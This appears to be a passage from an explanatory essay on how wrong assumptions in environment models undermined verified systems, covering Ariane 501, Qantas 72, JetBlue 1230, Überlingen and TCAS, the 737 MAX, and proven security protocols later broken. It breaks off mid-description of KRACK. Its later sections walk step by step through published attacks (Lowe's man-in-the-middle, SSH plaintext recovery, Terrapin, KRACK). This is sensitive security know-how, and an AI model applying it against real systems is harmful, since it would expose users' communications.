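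A realistic ground test would have found the error too. The supplier tested the inertial units rigorously against environmental conditions, in some respects beyond what Ariane 5 would need, but never with Ariane 5's flight path. Engineers had planned to use real units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified. After the accident, engineers ran the inertial software with the rocket's actual trajectory, and the units failed in the same way.

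Lions and his colleagues recommended switching off the alignment function right after lift-off and never letting a sensor stop sending its best estimate. They also wanted the project to include trajectory data in its specifications and to search all flight software for "implicit assumptions" about the values that equipment supplies. In its *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report*, ESA promised to simulate real trajectories on the inertial system's electronics and to critically reappraise all the software. According to Furniss, the measures could cost up to $320 million.

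### Qantas 72, 2008

Ariane 5's inertial units failed together. On Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, only one of the three air data units went wrong, but the flight control computers still acted on its faulty readings.

On 7 October 2008, the flight was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board when one unit began to send brief false values, or spikes. The dangerous spikes were in the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls, so the flight-control computers respond to a high reading by pushing the nose down. False angle-of-attack readings also set off the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, though assumptions about pilots mattered more in those accidents.

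The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigation report, *In-flight upset* (2011), explains that the computers normally averaged the angles from units 1 and 2 and used all three units to check for disagreement. If unit 1 or 2 differed too much from the others, the computers kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the disagreement lasted more than one second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.

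These rules dealt well with a single short spike, and also with a reading that stayed wrong. They could not deal with two spikes 1.2 seconds apart:

1. Unit 1's angle jumped far above the true value, about 2.3°, and the computers held on to the 2.3°.
2. The spike ended within a second, so the computers did not reject the unit.
3. A second spike, of 50.6°, was present when the 1.2 seconds ran out.
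4. The computers averaged 50.6° and 2.3°, got about 26°, and moved the elevators (the control surfaces on the tail) by 10° to push the nose down.

Airbus reconstructed this sequence in a simulator and reproduced the recorded elevator movements when the false 26° lasted about 0.4 seconds after the hold ended.

For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots could not control the aircraft's pitch. The aircraft dropped 650 feet, and almost everyone without a seat belt hit the ceiling. A second, smaller dive followed less than three minutes later. Airbus matched it in the simulator with a sequence of at least four spikes. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

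Airbus had started with the algorithm from the A320, which had passed certification in 1988. In December 1991, during a test flight of an A340, which shares the A330's flight-control system, the two units on one side temporarily gave wrong angles, and the computers rejected the third unit, which was right. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm and added the 1.2-second hold. The ATSB concluded that Airbus had not fully considered what frequent spikes from one unit could do.

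The computers followed their requirements during the accident. Airbus had written those requirements in a graphical language with formally defined symbols, generated much of the software from them automatically, and tested the design in simulators before building it. The final safety assessment ran to more than 2,000 pages. A formal language reduces mistakes in turning requirements into code, but the hold was a mistake in the requirements themselves. The ATSB commented that nobody can guarantee that all the requirements and assumptions are correct, except in the simplest systems.

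Model checking could have found the gap, depending on how the engineers modelled a faulty unit. One requirement was that the aircraft must behave acceptably if one of the three angles had a "runaway". If the engineers had modelled a runaway as a reading that goes wrong and stays wrong, a model checker would have missed the two spikes. If their model had let one unit send any values at any time, it would have included the spikes, and a complete search would have found them. Engineers could have built that model without knowing why a unit might do this, as long as they didn't assume that it couldn't.

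Nobody has established why the unit sent wrong values as valid data. Its processor was probably attaching the label of one quantity to the value of another. The investigators thought a single rare event had started this in slightly susceptible hardware. They considered software faults, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference unlikely causes. They could neither confirm nor exclude that a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck a chip.

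Airbus first gave crews a procedure for dealing with such a unit. The ATSB recorded that Airbus then changed the algorithm so that wrong data from any one unit cannot affect it. The unit's manufacturer also improved its self-tests, none of which had checked for this kind of fault in the air data.

### JetBlue 1230 and the A320 recall

Seventeen years later, Airbus gave radiation as the explanation for another sudden dive. On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an A320 bound from Cancún to Newark, was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from the preliminary report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reposted under the title *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026).

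The A320 has two elevator aileron computers, which move the control surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes JetBlue's fault report, which attributed the dive to the second computer. The autopilot stayed on throughout the dive. Mechanics later replaced the computer.

After analysing a recent event, Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that strong solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need. It alerted airlines that one type of elevator aileron computer was vulnerable to solar flares when running software version L104. In the worst case, an elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure.

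Regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, except for short flights without passengers to reach a workshop. Kammel and Philip (2025) reported in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* that about 6,000 aircraft potentially needed the change. In the United States, the order covered 2,007 aircraft, of which about 550 might need work, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026). Labour was estimated at three hours and $255 per aircraft.

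For most newer aircraft, the repair was essentially to go back from L104, a recent software update, to version L103+. This suggests that the older software tolerated or corrected corrupted data better than L104 did, though Airbus has not published the details. Some older aircraft needed new hardware, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*.

If Airbus is right, the false assumption was about the trusted computing base. A program and a proof about it normally rely on memory to keep the values stored there. A high-energy particle can flip a bit in memory and change a value without leaving lasting damage.

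Such a particle could also have come from beyond the solar system rather than from a solar flare. Cosmic rays reach aircraft at cruising height all the time, and one could have had the same effect on a day with no unusual solar activity. In its Qantas investigation, the ATSB had already described particle strikes as an ongoing risk to airborne equipment. The source matters to airlines because flares are occasional and airlines can receive warnings of them, whereas every flight is exposed to cosmic rays. Grounding aircraft during solar storms would have reduced the risk from flares but not from cosmic rays, while changing the computers could reduce both.

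Investigators and regulators have been more cautious than Airbus about the cause. The NTSB's preliminary report, from January 2026, mentions "a concern with ELAC [elevator aileron computer] software design as a possible contributing factor". In July 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) replaced its emergency order with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which also calls a malfunction of the computer only a "possible contributing factor". Neither these documents nor the American order mentions radiation.

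Three passengers who are suing JetBlue, Airbus and the computer's maker, Thales, have questioned the solar explanation. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports their lawyers' argument that French experts had attributed the dive to a switch from one elevator aileron computer to another, not to radiation. The French notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, says that the dive lasted four to five seconds and probably happened during such a switch, but it attributes this to preliminary information from the American authorities, so it isn't an independent French finding. Both explanations could be true, since corrupted data could have caused a fault that led to the switch.

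The NTSB sent the computers to Thales in France for examination and had the manufacturers of other components test them. In August 2026, the copy of the NTSB's record on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent search site, still listed the investigation as ongoing. Until the NTSB publishes its findings, the solar flare is Airbus's explanation for the dive, and the evidence for it is not public.

### From mechanism to frequency

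The Ariane and Qantas investigations provide strong evidence of how the failures happened because engineers reproduced both in simulation, using recorded or reconstructed data. For Ariane, they also recovered both inertial units and read the error from the units' memory. Nobody has yet published a comparable reconstruction for JetBlue 1230.

It is much harder to learn from an accident how often that kind of failure will happen. Ariane 5 is an exception, because the horizontal bias would have exceeded its limit on every flight with the same trajectory and software. For Qantas 72, the ATSB counted one upset of this kind in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s, or about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. It classed the failure as "hazardous", a category that includes failures that seriously injure a small proportion of the people on board. European certification guidance allowed such failures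 a probability of up to 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the ATSB concluded that the design's weakness was within the acceptable range.

A rate estimated from one event is very uncertain. If such upsets happen independently and at a constant rate, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The record is therefore consistent with rates from a hundredth of the limit to twice the limit.

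The fault probably did not occur at the same rate in every air data unit. It appeared three times in over 128 million hours of operation, and two of those were in the same unit on the same aircraft, in 2006 and 2008. The ATSB thought that only a few units were susceptible. If so, an average over the whole fleet would understate the danger to passengers on aircraft with a susceptible unit and overstate it for everybody else.

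The other two occasions caused no dive, and investigators learned of their significance only because they were investigating the one that did. Investigators may never hear of a false assumption that does no harm. For example, if an A320's second landing gear leg touched down late on a long, dry runway before 1993, the aircraft would have stopped a little further along.

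## Accident reports: wrong assumptions about pilots

Environment models also contain assumptions about people, such as what a pilot will do when an alarm sounds. These assumptions matter in practice because most of the deaths in MacKenzie's tally of computer-related accidents involved the way people and computers work together.

Two aviation cases are unusually well documented. In 2002, two aircraft collided over southern Germany although both carried a working collision-avoidance system. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after pilots did not respond to a fault as the safety assessment had assumed. No one had proved that either system would keep aircraft safe. Researchers had written a formal specification of the collision-avoidance system, while the 737 MAX had only been certified.

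### How two aircraft agree on who climbs

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II, works independently of controllers on the ground. It sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude, and recalculates every second how long each aircraft will take to reach its closest point. At cruising height, it issues a "traffic" warning when 48 seconds remain. If the danger persists at 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken instruction such as "climb, climb". The computers on the two aircraft coordinate, so when one crew hears "climb" the other hears "descend". The lower aircraft is normally told to descend, so that the instructions don't make their paths cross.

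These figures come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency. The report also describes the assumed response, in which a pilot starts the manoeuvre within five seconds, accelerates vertically at about a quarter of g, and settles at a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute.

A short calculation shows how much depends on this. A pilot who responds as assumed reaches 25 feet per second about three seconds after starting, and moves about 710 feet up or down in the 35 seconds available. If two aircraft start at the same height, the result depends on the second pilot:

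| Second pilot's response | Vertical distance after 35 seconds |
|---|---|
| Follows the advisory as assumed | about 1,420 feet |
| Follows it five seconds later than assumed | about 1,300 feet |
| Does nothing | about 710 feet |
| Does the opposite, with the same timing | 0 feet |

The system therefore has a large margin for pilots who respond slowly or even ignore its instructions, but none for a pilot who does the opposite.

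### The formal specification

In *Requirements Specification for Process-Control Systems* (1992), Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues used TCAS II to try out a formal language for writing requirements. The language describes a system as a set of states, with exact logical conditions for moving between them. A typical condition in a later formal model of TCAS II, excerpted in *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, classes a nearby aircraft as "other traffic" if, for example, the aircraft is on the ground, or if its altitude reports have stopped and TCAS has no valid bearing for it.

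Mats Heimdahl and Leveson later automated two checks on specifications like this and tried them on TCAS II. They called a specification complete if it defines a response to every combination of inputs, and consistent if no combination triggers two conflicting responses. For instance, the completeness check would report a gap if no rule covered aircraft with a valid range but no valid bearing.

The checks are useful because people easily miss such gaps in a long document. But they concern what Rushby called internal consistency, and can only cover inputs that the specification mentions. A specification could define an advisory for every possible range, bearing and altitude and still have no input for an order from a controller.

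### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M with 69 people on board was flying from Moscow to Barcelona. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, on crossing paths near the town of Überlingen on Lake Constance.

Controllers in Zurich were responsible for this airspace. One was covering two workstations while his colleague rested, which managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the direct telephone lines and the visual conflict warning on his screen. Controllers in Karlsruhe noticed the danger two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to call him.

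| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the crew to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS: "climb, climb"; the crew start to descend | TCAS: "descend, descend"; the captain obeys within about two seconds |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
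| 21:35:19 | | The crew report a "TCAS descent", which the controller does not hear |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. A copilot on the Tupolev, who had no official duties on that flight, twice pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb. The first time, the captain answered, "He is guiding us down." The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left. The controller didn't know about the advisories because TCAS did not transmit them to the ground.

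Specialists at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, simulated the encounter and found that TCAS had followed its design. Its first advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately.

According to the BFU, TCAS makes sense only if crews worldwide rely on it and comply. The official documents gave this assumption about pilots poor support. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) warned against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, but put the warning in a volume that mainly contains technical specifications. ICAO's operating procedures allowed pilots to use their "best judgement" and did not cover a controller's order that contradicted TCAS. In its guide, the manufacturer told pilots to follow advisories but also described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres contrary to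 an advisory, but another passage listed controllers' instructions among the most important means of avoiding a collision.

The Tupolev pilots had studied TCAS in class and on a parked aircraft but had never practised with it in a simulator. The investigators thought the captain might not have known that the other crew would normally receive the opposite advisory. They believed the Tupolev crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. His instruction began only seven seconds before the advisory.

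TCAS could also have reversed its advice, telling the Boeing to climb once it was clear that the Tupolev was descending. The version on both aircraft allowed this under the following conditions:

- At least nine seconds have passed since the first advisory, and at least four remain before the predicted collision.
- The new directions would leave more vertical distance than the old ones, and more than 100 feet.
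- The aircraft are already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction.

The Tupolev and the Boeing were descending at almost the same rate. Eight seconds before the collision, they were still less than 100 feet apart in height, so TCAS never reversed its advice. The designers had restricted reversals because frequent ones would make pilots trust the system less. This also limited how TCAS could respond when a pilot disobeyed it.

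Engineers had developed a modification, CP 112, before the accident. When Eurocontrol reran the encounter with it, TCAS reversed its advice and the aircraft passed safely, provided that the Boeing's crew obeyed the new instruction. The modified system still assumes that at least one crew will cooperate, which is a weaker assumption than the original system made.

### ACAS X and its model pilot

The FAA has developed a successor, ACAS X, and researchers have proved theorems about it. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) returns to an earlier safety theorem, which Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues had proved. With the notation slightly simplified, it reads:

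(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol

Here L is the condition that the current advisory will keep the aircraft apart without any further advisory, and init contains simple starting conditions. In each round, the system either issues a new advisory that satisfies L or does nothing (skip). The pilot then accelerates up or down (acc), and the aircraft move (motion). The star allows any number of rounds. The square brackets mean that the statement after them, nocol (no collision), holds after every possible run.

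This formula represents the pilot as acc, and the theorem covers only pilots who behave as acc allows. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* notes that the earlier models are safe under assumptions about such things as the pilot's reaction time. The modeled pilot may react late, up to a limit, but then complies.

Jeannin's team compared their theorem with the advice given by a development version of ACAS X and found situations where the advice did not meet the theorem's conditions for safety. These counterexamples are a success for formal methods, since the developers could examine them before airlines installed the system. But the comparison assumed that pilots obey the advice, so it would not find cases where a crew descends after a TCAS instruction to climb.

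*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) goes further by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots, because each pilot decides separately, with a different understanding of the situation, and their actions may interfere despite good intentions. This is a fair description of Überlingen. The model must still limit what the second pilot can do, because no advice could guarantee safety from an aircraft that can go anywhere.

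### Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and at high angles of attack they tend to push the nose up. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack passed a threshold in manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the angle-of-attack reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

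MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. In its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2022) listed this as the first safety issue, followed by MCAS's repeated commands and the amount of control it had over the stabiliser.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left sensor reading about 20° higher than the right one. It crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off, its left sensor reading jumped to 74.5°, 59° above the right. The aircraft crashed near Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board.

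Boeing had considered an unwanted activation of MCAS before certification. It classed the hazard as "major", which ranks above "minor" but below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A major failure may reduce the crew's control or add to their workload. As NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains, this classification depended on a timely response from the pilots. The reasoning ran as follows:

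1. A fault makes MCAS move the stabiliser when it should not.
2. The pilots notice at once and correct it.
3. The worst effect is therefore extra work for the crew, so the hazard is major.
4. The equipment behind MCAS needs to meet only the requirements for a major hazard.

Without step 2, the hazard would have been catastrophic, and the FAA would have expected a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour and a design in which no single failure could cause the disaster. One sensor could not have met that standard, so the assumption about pilots helped determine how many sensors the aircraft used.

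Boeing told the NTSB about four assumptions, all consistent with FAA rules and guidance, which it used for flight controls on all its models.

| Boeing's assumption | What happened on the accident flights |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognise an unwanted movement and can counter it with the normal controls | The Lion Air crew countered more than 20 movements in six minutes, but not the last few completely |
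| Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength | The Ethiopian crew had to keep pulling on the control column after they had apparently cut off the electric trim |
| Pilots immediately re-trim to remove heavy control forces | The Ethiopian captain only partly reversed the first movement |
| Pilots follow the procedure they have memorised | Neither crew carried it out at the first movement; the Ethiopian crew later used its cutout switches, but apparently turned them back on |

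FAA guidance was also optimistic about how quickly pilots respond. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* describes an assumption that pilots flying manually will recognise a problem within one second and act within three. On the Ethiopian flight, the first stabiliser movement lasted nine seconds, and the captain began to trim against it about three seconds after it ended, or about 12 seconds after it began, although he may have been pulling on the column earlier.

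Boeing had tested its assumptions with pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly, without simulating a false sensor reading. The simulator pilots therefore saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and noticed the nose drop. The accident pilots also had warnings that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and their control column shook to warn of a stall. Pilots usually respond to a stall by lowering the nose, but these crews needed to raise it.

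The FAA asked an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), to examine the certification. Boeing had first designed MCAS for high-speed turns and later extended it to low speeds. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reported that MCAS had grown from relatively benign to much more aggressive, while Boeing failed to update some of the certification documents. The panel also found that MCAS had been removed from the draft of the crew's operating manual. As a result, the FAA board that judged training needs was not fully aware of it, and pilots were unlikely to know it existed.

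There is no public record of a formal proof of MCAS. A proof that assumed the pilot reverses any unwanted stabiliser movement within four seconds would have had the same flaw as the safety assessment.

### Was it operator error?

The case for blaming the crews is serious. The Tupolev's manual prohibited what its pilots did. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same false readings on the same aircraft, cut off the electric trim and landed safely. After the Lion Air crash, and four months before the Ethiopian one, the FAA ordered a revision to the flight manual that described the symptoms and told pilots to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight.

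All of this is relevant to how airlines train pilots, but it does little to defend the safety assessments, which had to predict what pilots would do, not what they should do. The assumption that pilots respond correctly is false whenever a pilot makes an error. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, described a gap between what the MAX's certification had assumed about pilots and what these crews faced, in remarks reported by the Flight Safety Foundation.

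The Lion Air flight that landed safely is weaker evidence for operator error than it looks. Its captain turned the switches off, turned them back on, found that the problem returned, and turned them off again, and the crew worked through three checklists. This showed that a crew could recover, but Boeing had assumed that trained crews in general would recover promptly. The NTSB found that the crews on all three flights responded differently from one another and that none responded as Boeing had assumed.

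The blame is more evenly spread at Überlingen. The BFU named the Tupolev's descent and the controller's late instruction as immediate causes, and the contradictory rules and Zurich's staffing as systemic ones. TCAS works only if pilots obey it, so it was reasonable to assume that they would, but rules and training had to make that assumption true. Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS advisories even when a controller instructs them otherwise.

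People can make an assumption about pilots true by giving pilots instructions, which is impossible for an assumption about gravity. But issuing a document may not be enough, as the Ethiopian crash showed. In the 737 MAX case, the model of the pilot was clearly wrong, and Boeing could have discovered this by simulating the sensor fault itself.

### Why pilots are harder to bound than physics

An engineer can look up a train's top speed or calculate a rocket's trajectory, but no comparable limit applies to a pilot's response, which may be late, incomplete or in the wrong direction. After Qantas 72, engineers could model a faulty sensor as one that sends any values at all, because two good sensors remained. A model of a pilot has to exclude some behaviour, because some actions will crash any aircraft, and engineers can't use a law of nature to decide which behaviour to exclude.

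The response also depends on the fault. For MCAS, the probability of a crash caused by a false reading is

P(crash) = P(false reading) × P(crew does not recover, given the false reading).

Boeing's simulator sessions were relevant to a different probability, the chance that a crew fails to recover when the stabiliser moves and nothing else is wrong. The false sensor reading both caused the stabiliser to move and set off alarms that made it harder for the pilots to understand why it was moving. Engineers often protect against a broken part by adding a backup that fails independently. Here the pilots were the sensor's backup, but its failure affected them too.

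Crews vary in ways that a model is unlikely to include. When the Boeing over Überlingen received a TCAS command to descend, its captain was flying alone while the copilot returned from the lavatory. The Tupolev pilot who questioned his plane's descent was an extra crew member with no authority. Test pilots may not be typical either. HeraldNet's *Safety board Boeing should reconsider pilots response time* reports a suggestion that manufacturers test aircraft with ordinary airline pilots as well as highly experienced test pilots.

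The probability is hard to measure directly because dangerous faults are rare. The three Lion Air and Ethiopian flights are too few for a reliable estimate, and they came to investigators' attention because two of them crashed. Simulators can provide more cases, but pilots in a simulator usually expect something to go wrong.

In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry found no method for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design, and it judged the existing qualitative methods not "very satisfactory". In 2019, the NTSB thought that researchers had probably developed better methods, but that manufacturers did not commonly use them and the FAA did not require them. The NTSB's seven recommendations asked the FAA to develop such methods with human performance experts and build them into certification. They also asked the FAA to make Boeing and other manufacturers reconsider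 their assumptions about pilots, considering every alarm a fault could set off. The JATR panel wanted designers to remove hazards from the aircraft where possible and rely less on pilots to deal with them, which would make a wrong assumption about pilots less dangerous.

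## Security protocols proved secure and then broken

Security protocols, the rules that computers follow to identify each other and exchange secret messages, often have published proofs of security, unlike the aircraft and rockets in these accident reports. Researchers have still broken several of the proven protocols, usually by exploiting something that the environment model left out, such as a dishonest participant or a message that arrives in pieces, rather than by finding an error in the deductions.

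The environment model for a protocol has to include an attacker. Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao defined the standard attacker model in 1983. As *The Logic of Authentication Protocols* explains, every message passes through this attacker, who can read, alter or redirect it but can decrypt it only with the right key. The model is deliberately pessimistic, like assuming a faulty sensor may send any value.

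### Needham–Schroeder

In 1978, Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two people on a network confirm each other's identity. It uses public-key encryption, which lets anyone encrypt a message for Alice but only Alice decrypt it. Without the steps for fetching keys, it has three messages:

1. Alice sends Bob her name and a new random number, encrypted for Bob.
2. Bob returns Alice's number with a random number of his own, encrypted for Alice.
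3. Alice returns Bob's number, encrypted for Bob.

Only Bob could have read Alice's number, so Alice concludes that Bob is replying. Bob reasons in the same way about his own number.

Needham later developed a logic for checking such reasoning with Burrows and Abadi. *A Logic of Authentication* gives rules for what each participant may believe after each message. For example, if Alice believes she shares a key only with Bob and sees a message encrypted with it, she may believe Bob once sent that message. The logic allows for hostile outsiders, but the paper states that it makes "no attempt to deal with the authentication of an untrustworthy principal", meaning a dishonest participant. An early version of this work contained a proof of the Needham–Schroeder protocol.

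*An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (Lowe, 1995) describes an attack that needs such a participant. Suppose Ivan is an ordinary user of the network, and Alice contacts him for a legitimate reason.

1. Alice sends Ivan her name and random number, encrypted for Ivan.
2. Ivan decrypts them, encrypts them again for Bob, and sends them to Bob as if he were Alice.
3. Bob replies with both numbers, encrypted for Alice. Ivan can't read this reply, but he passes it on to Alice as his own.
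4. Alice finds her number in it, as she expected, and returns the other number encrypted for Ivan.
5. Ivan decrypts Bob's number and sends it to Bob, who now believes that he is talking to Alice.

If Bob is a bank, Ivan can then ask it in Alice's name to transfer £1,000 to his own account. Adding Bob's name to the second message fixes the flaw, because Alice would then see that the reply had come from Bob when she was expecting one from Ivan.

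The protocol had been public for 17 years. A second paper by Lowe, *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, describes how he analysed it with a model checker. He gave the intruder every ability he could think of, including an account on the network, and had the program search for attacks. It confirmed that Alice can rely on Bob having taken part, but found the attack when it checked whether Bob can rely on Alice having taken part.

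Lowe called the earlier proof "incorrect". This is a little harsh, since Burrows and colleagues had said that their logic did not cover dishonest participants. But honesty was a poor assumption for a large network, where nobody can vouch for every user.

Lowe then ran the model checker on the repaired protocol and found no attack on a system in which Alice and Bob each take part once. He proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply one on this small system. The assumptions he listed about encryption included that an attacker cannot alter an encrypted message before replaying it. Lowe warned that this can fail with cipher block chaining, a common way to encrypt long messages, because an attacker may be able to cut the encrypted message into usable parts. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008), in *Justifying a Dolev-Yao Model under Active Attacks*, later proved the repaired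 protocol secure without treating encryption as a perfect black box.

### SSH and messages in pieces

Cipher block chaining was also the usual encryption method in SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to remote computers. Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2002), in *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme*, found a theoretical weakness in how SSH used it. They proposed several small changes and proved that the changed versions keep messages secret and intact, even against an attacker who can submit altered messages for decryption.

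Their model of decryption was simpler than what a real server does, as a later analysis pointed out.

| In the 2002 model | On a real server |
|---|---|
| A complete encrypted packet arrives at once | Data arrive in pieces, and an attacker can choose the pieces |
| Packets have no length field | Each packet starts with its length in encrypted form, which the server must decrypt to know how much more data to expect |
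| All errors look the same | OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH software, reacted differently to different errors |

That analysis accompanied an attack that used all three differences. *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* (Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, 2009) describes an attacker who has copied one encrypted block from a connection and wants to read it. The attacker sends the block to the server as the start of a new packet. The server decrypts it and treats the first 32 bits as the packet's length. The attacker then sends more blocks, one at a time, until the server has received that much data, checks the packet's authentication code and reports an error because the code is wrong. The amount of data sent reveals the length, and therefore 32 bits of the secret block.

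OpenSSH rejected implausible lengths, so the attack recovered 32 bits only about once in 2¹⁸ (262,144) attempts. A simpler version recovered 14 bits about once in 16,384. Every failure also closes the connection, so the attacker needs a secret that the victim sends repeatedly, such as a password that a program submits whenever it reconnects. Albrecht and colleagues reliably recovered 32 bits from a server they had modified to improve the odds. Against an unmodified server, they recovered 14 bits several times but never 32 in the time they had. The experiments showed that the attack could work, but not that it was a practical way to steal passwords.

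One of the versions of SSH that Bellare and colleagues had proved secure would have been at least as vulnerable as ordinary SSH if somebody had added it to OpenSSH in the obvious way. An attacker could have recovered 32 bits of a secret that was sent repeatedly, with certainty, in at most 16,400 connections.

Three of the other proved versions resisted the attack, including one that used counter mode, which encrypts each block using a running count. Paterson and Watson's *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption* (2010) then proved SSH's counter mode secure in a model much closer to the real software, in which data accumulate in a buffer. In 2016, Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues proved three newer methods secure in *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites*, using a model in which encrypted data arrive in fragments. They also scanned the Internet and found about a million servers still open to some version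 of the 2009 attack.

### The counters that did not start at zero

The corrected model still had a gap. Each side of an SSH connection counts the packets it sends and receives, and the sender includes the current count in each packet's authentication code. If an attacker deletes an encrypted packet, the receiver's count no longer matches the sender's, and the next packet fails the check. But the counting begins during the unencrypted handshake, and in the original design it did not restart when encryption began.

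*Terrapin Attack* (Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk, 2023) shows how an attacker can use this to delete packets undetected. The attacker inserts a harmless extra message into the handshake, which makes the client's count one too high, and then deletes the first encrypted packet from the server. The second packet arrives with the count the client expects.

With this trick, an attacker can switch off some of SSH's optional protections, including one that makes it harder to infer what a user is typing from the timing of keystrokes. Bäumer and colleagues found that 71.6% of SSH servers supported an affected encryption method. They disclosed the attack to 33 vendors, and 28 had published patches by February 2024.

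The 2016 proofs assumed that both counters are at zero when encryption starts. Readers could not have learned this from the paper, which left out the relevant pseudocode. Bäumer and colleagues found the pseudocode in separate work by Hansen, one of the paper's authors, and found the same assumption in the model by Bellare and colleagues. Damien Miller, an OpenSSH developer, listed some of the proofs about SSH in his slides *Terrapin attack and strict kex* and summed up their effect as "So we all thought it was safe".

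In 2015, eight years before the attack on SSH, Cédric Fournet described a similar attack on a draft of TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects web traffic. The designers of TLS 1.3 then made its counters restart at zero, but apparently nobody checked whether SSH had the same problem.

OpenSSH's repair, called strict key exchange, forbids optional messages during the handshake. Bäumer (2024), in *Terrapin Attack*, noted that the earlier proofs hold once this repair is in place, so the engineers had changed the protocol to fit the proofs. However, *Finding SSH Strict Key Exchange Violations by State Learning* (2025) examined ten SSH programs that supported strict key exchange and found that seven violated its specification. One had a flaw that let an attacker run code on the server without logging in.

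### KRACK

The SSH proofs simplified a single mechanism, whereas the Wi-Fi weakness was in the interaction between two mechanisms that researchers had proved theorems about separately.

WPA2, the protocol that protected most Wi-Fi networks, begins with a four-way handshake in which the client (such as a phone) and the access point use a shared secret to derive a fresh session key. The third message tells the client to install the key, that is, start encrypting with it, and the fourth confirms that the client has done so.

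The encryption itself combines each message P with a stream of bits K that depends on the session key and a packet number. The encrypted message is C = P ⊕ K, where ⊕ means that two bits give 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. If the client ever uses the same packet number twice with the same key, K is the same both times, and

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂.

If two packets are encrypted with the same key and number, an attacker who knows or can guess one message can work out the other. Each packet therefore needs a new number, so the client counts up from the moment it installs the key.

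In 2005, C. He, M. Sundararajan and three colleagues proved that the handshake keeps the session key secret. Another proof showed that the encryption is secure as long as no packet number repeats under one key. The first proof did not establish that condition, because a client can install the same key twice while the key stays secret.

Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven published the key reinstallation attack, or KRACK, in 2017. Vanhoef and Piessens (2018), in *Release the Kraken*, describe it as follows:

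1. The attacker gets between the client and the access point by copying the access point on another radio channel. This allows the attacker to block and delay messages, but not to read them.
2. The attacker lets the first three handshake messages through and blocks the fourth. The client has already installed the key and begins to send encrypted data.
3. The access point has received no confirmation, so it sends the third message again.
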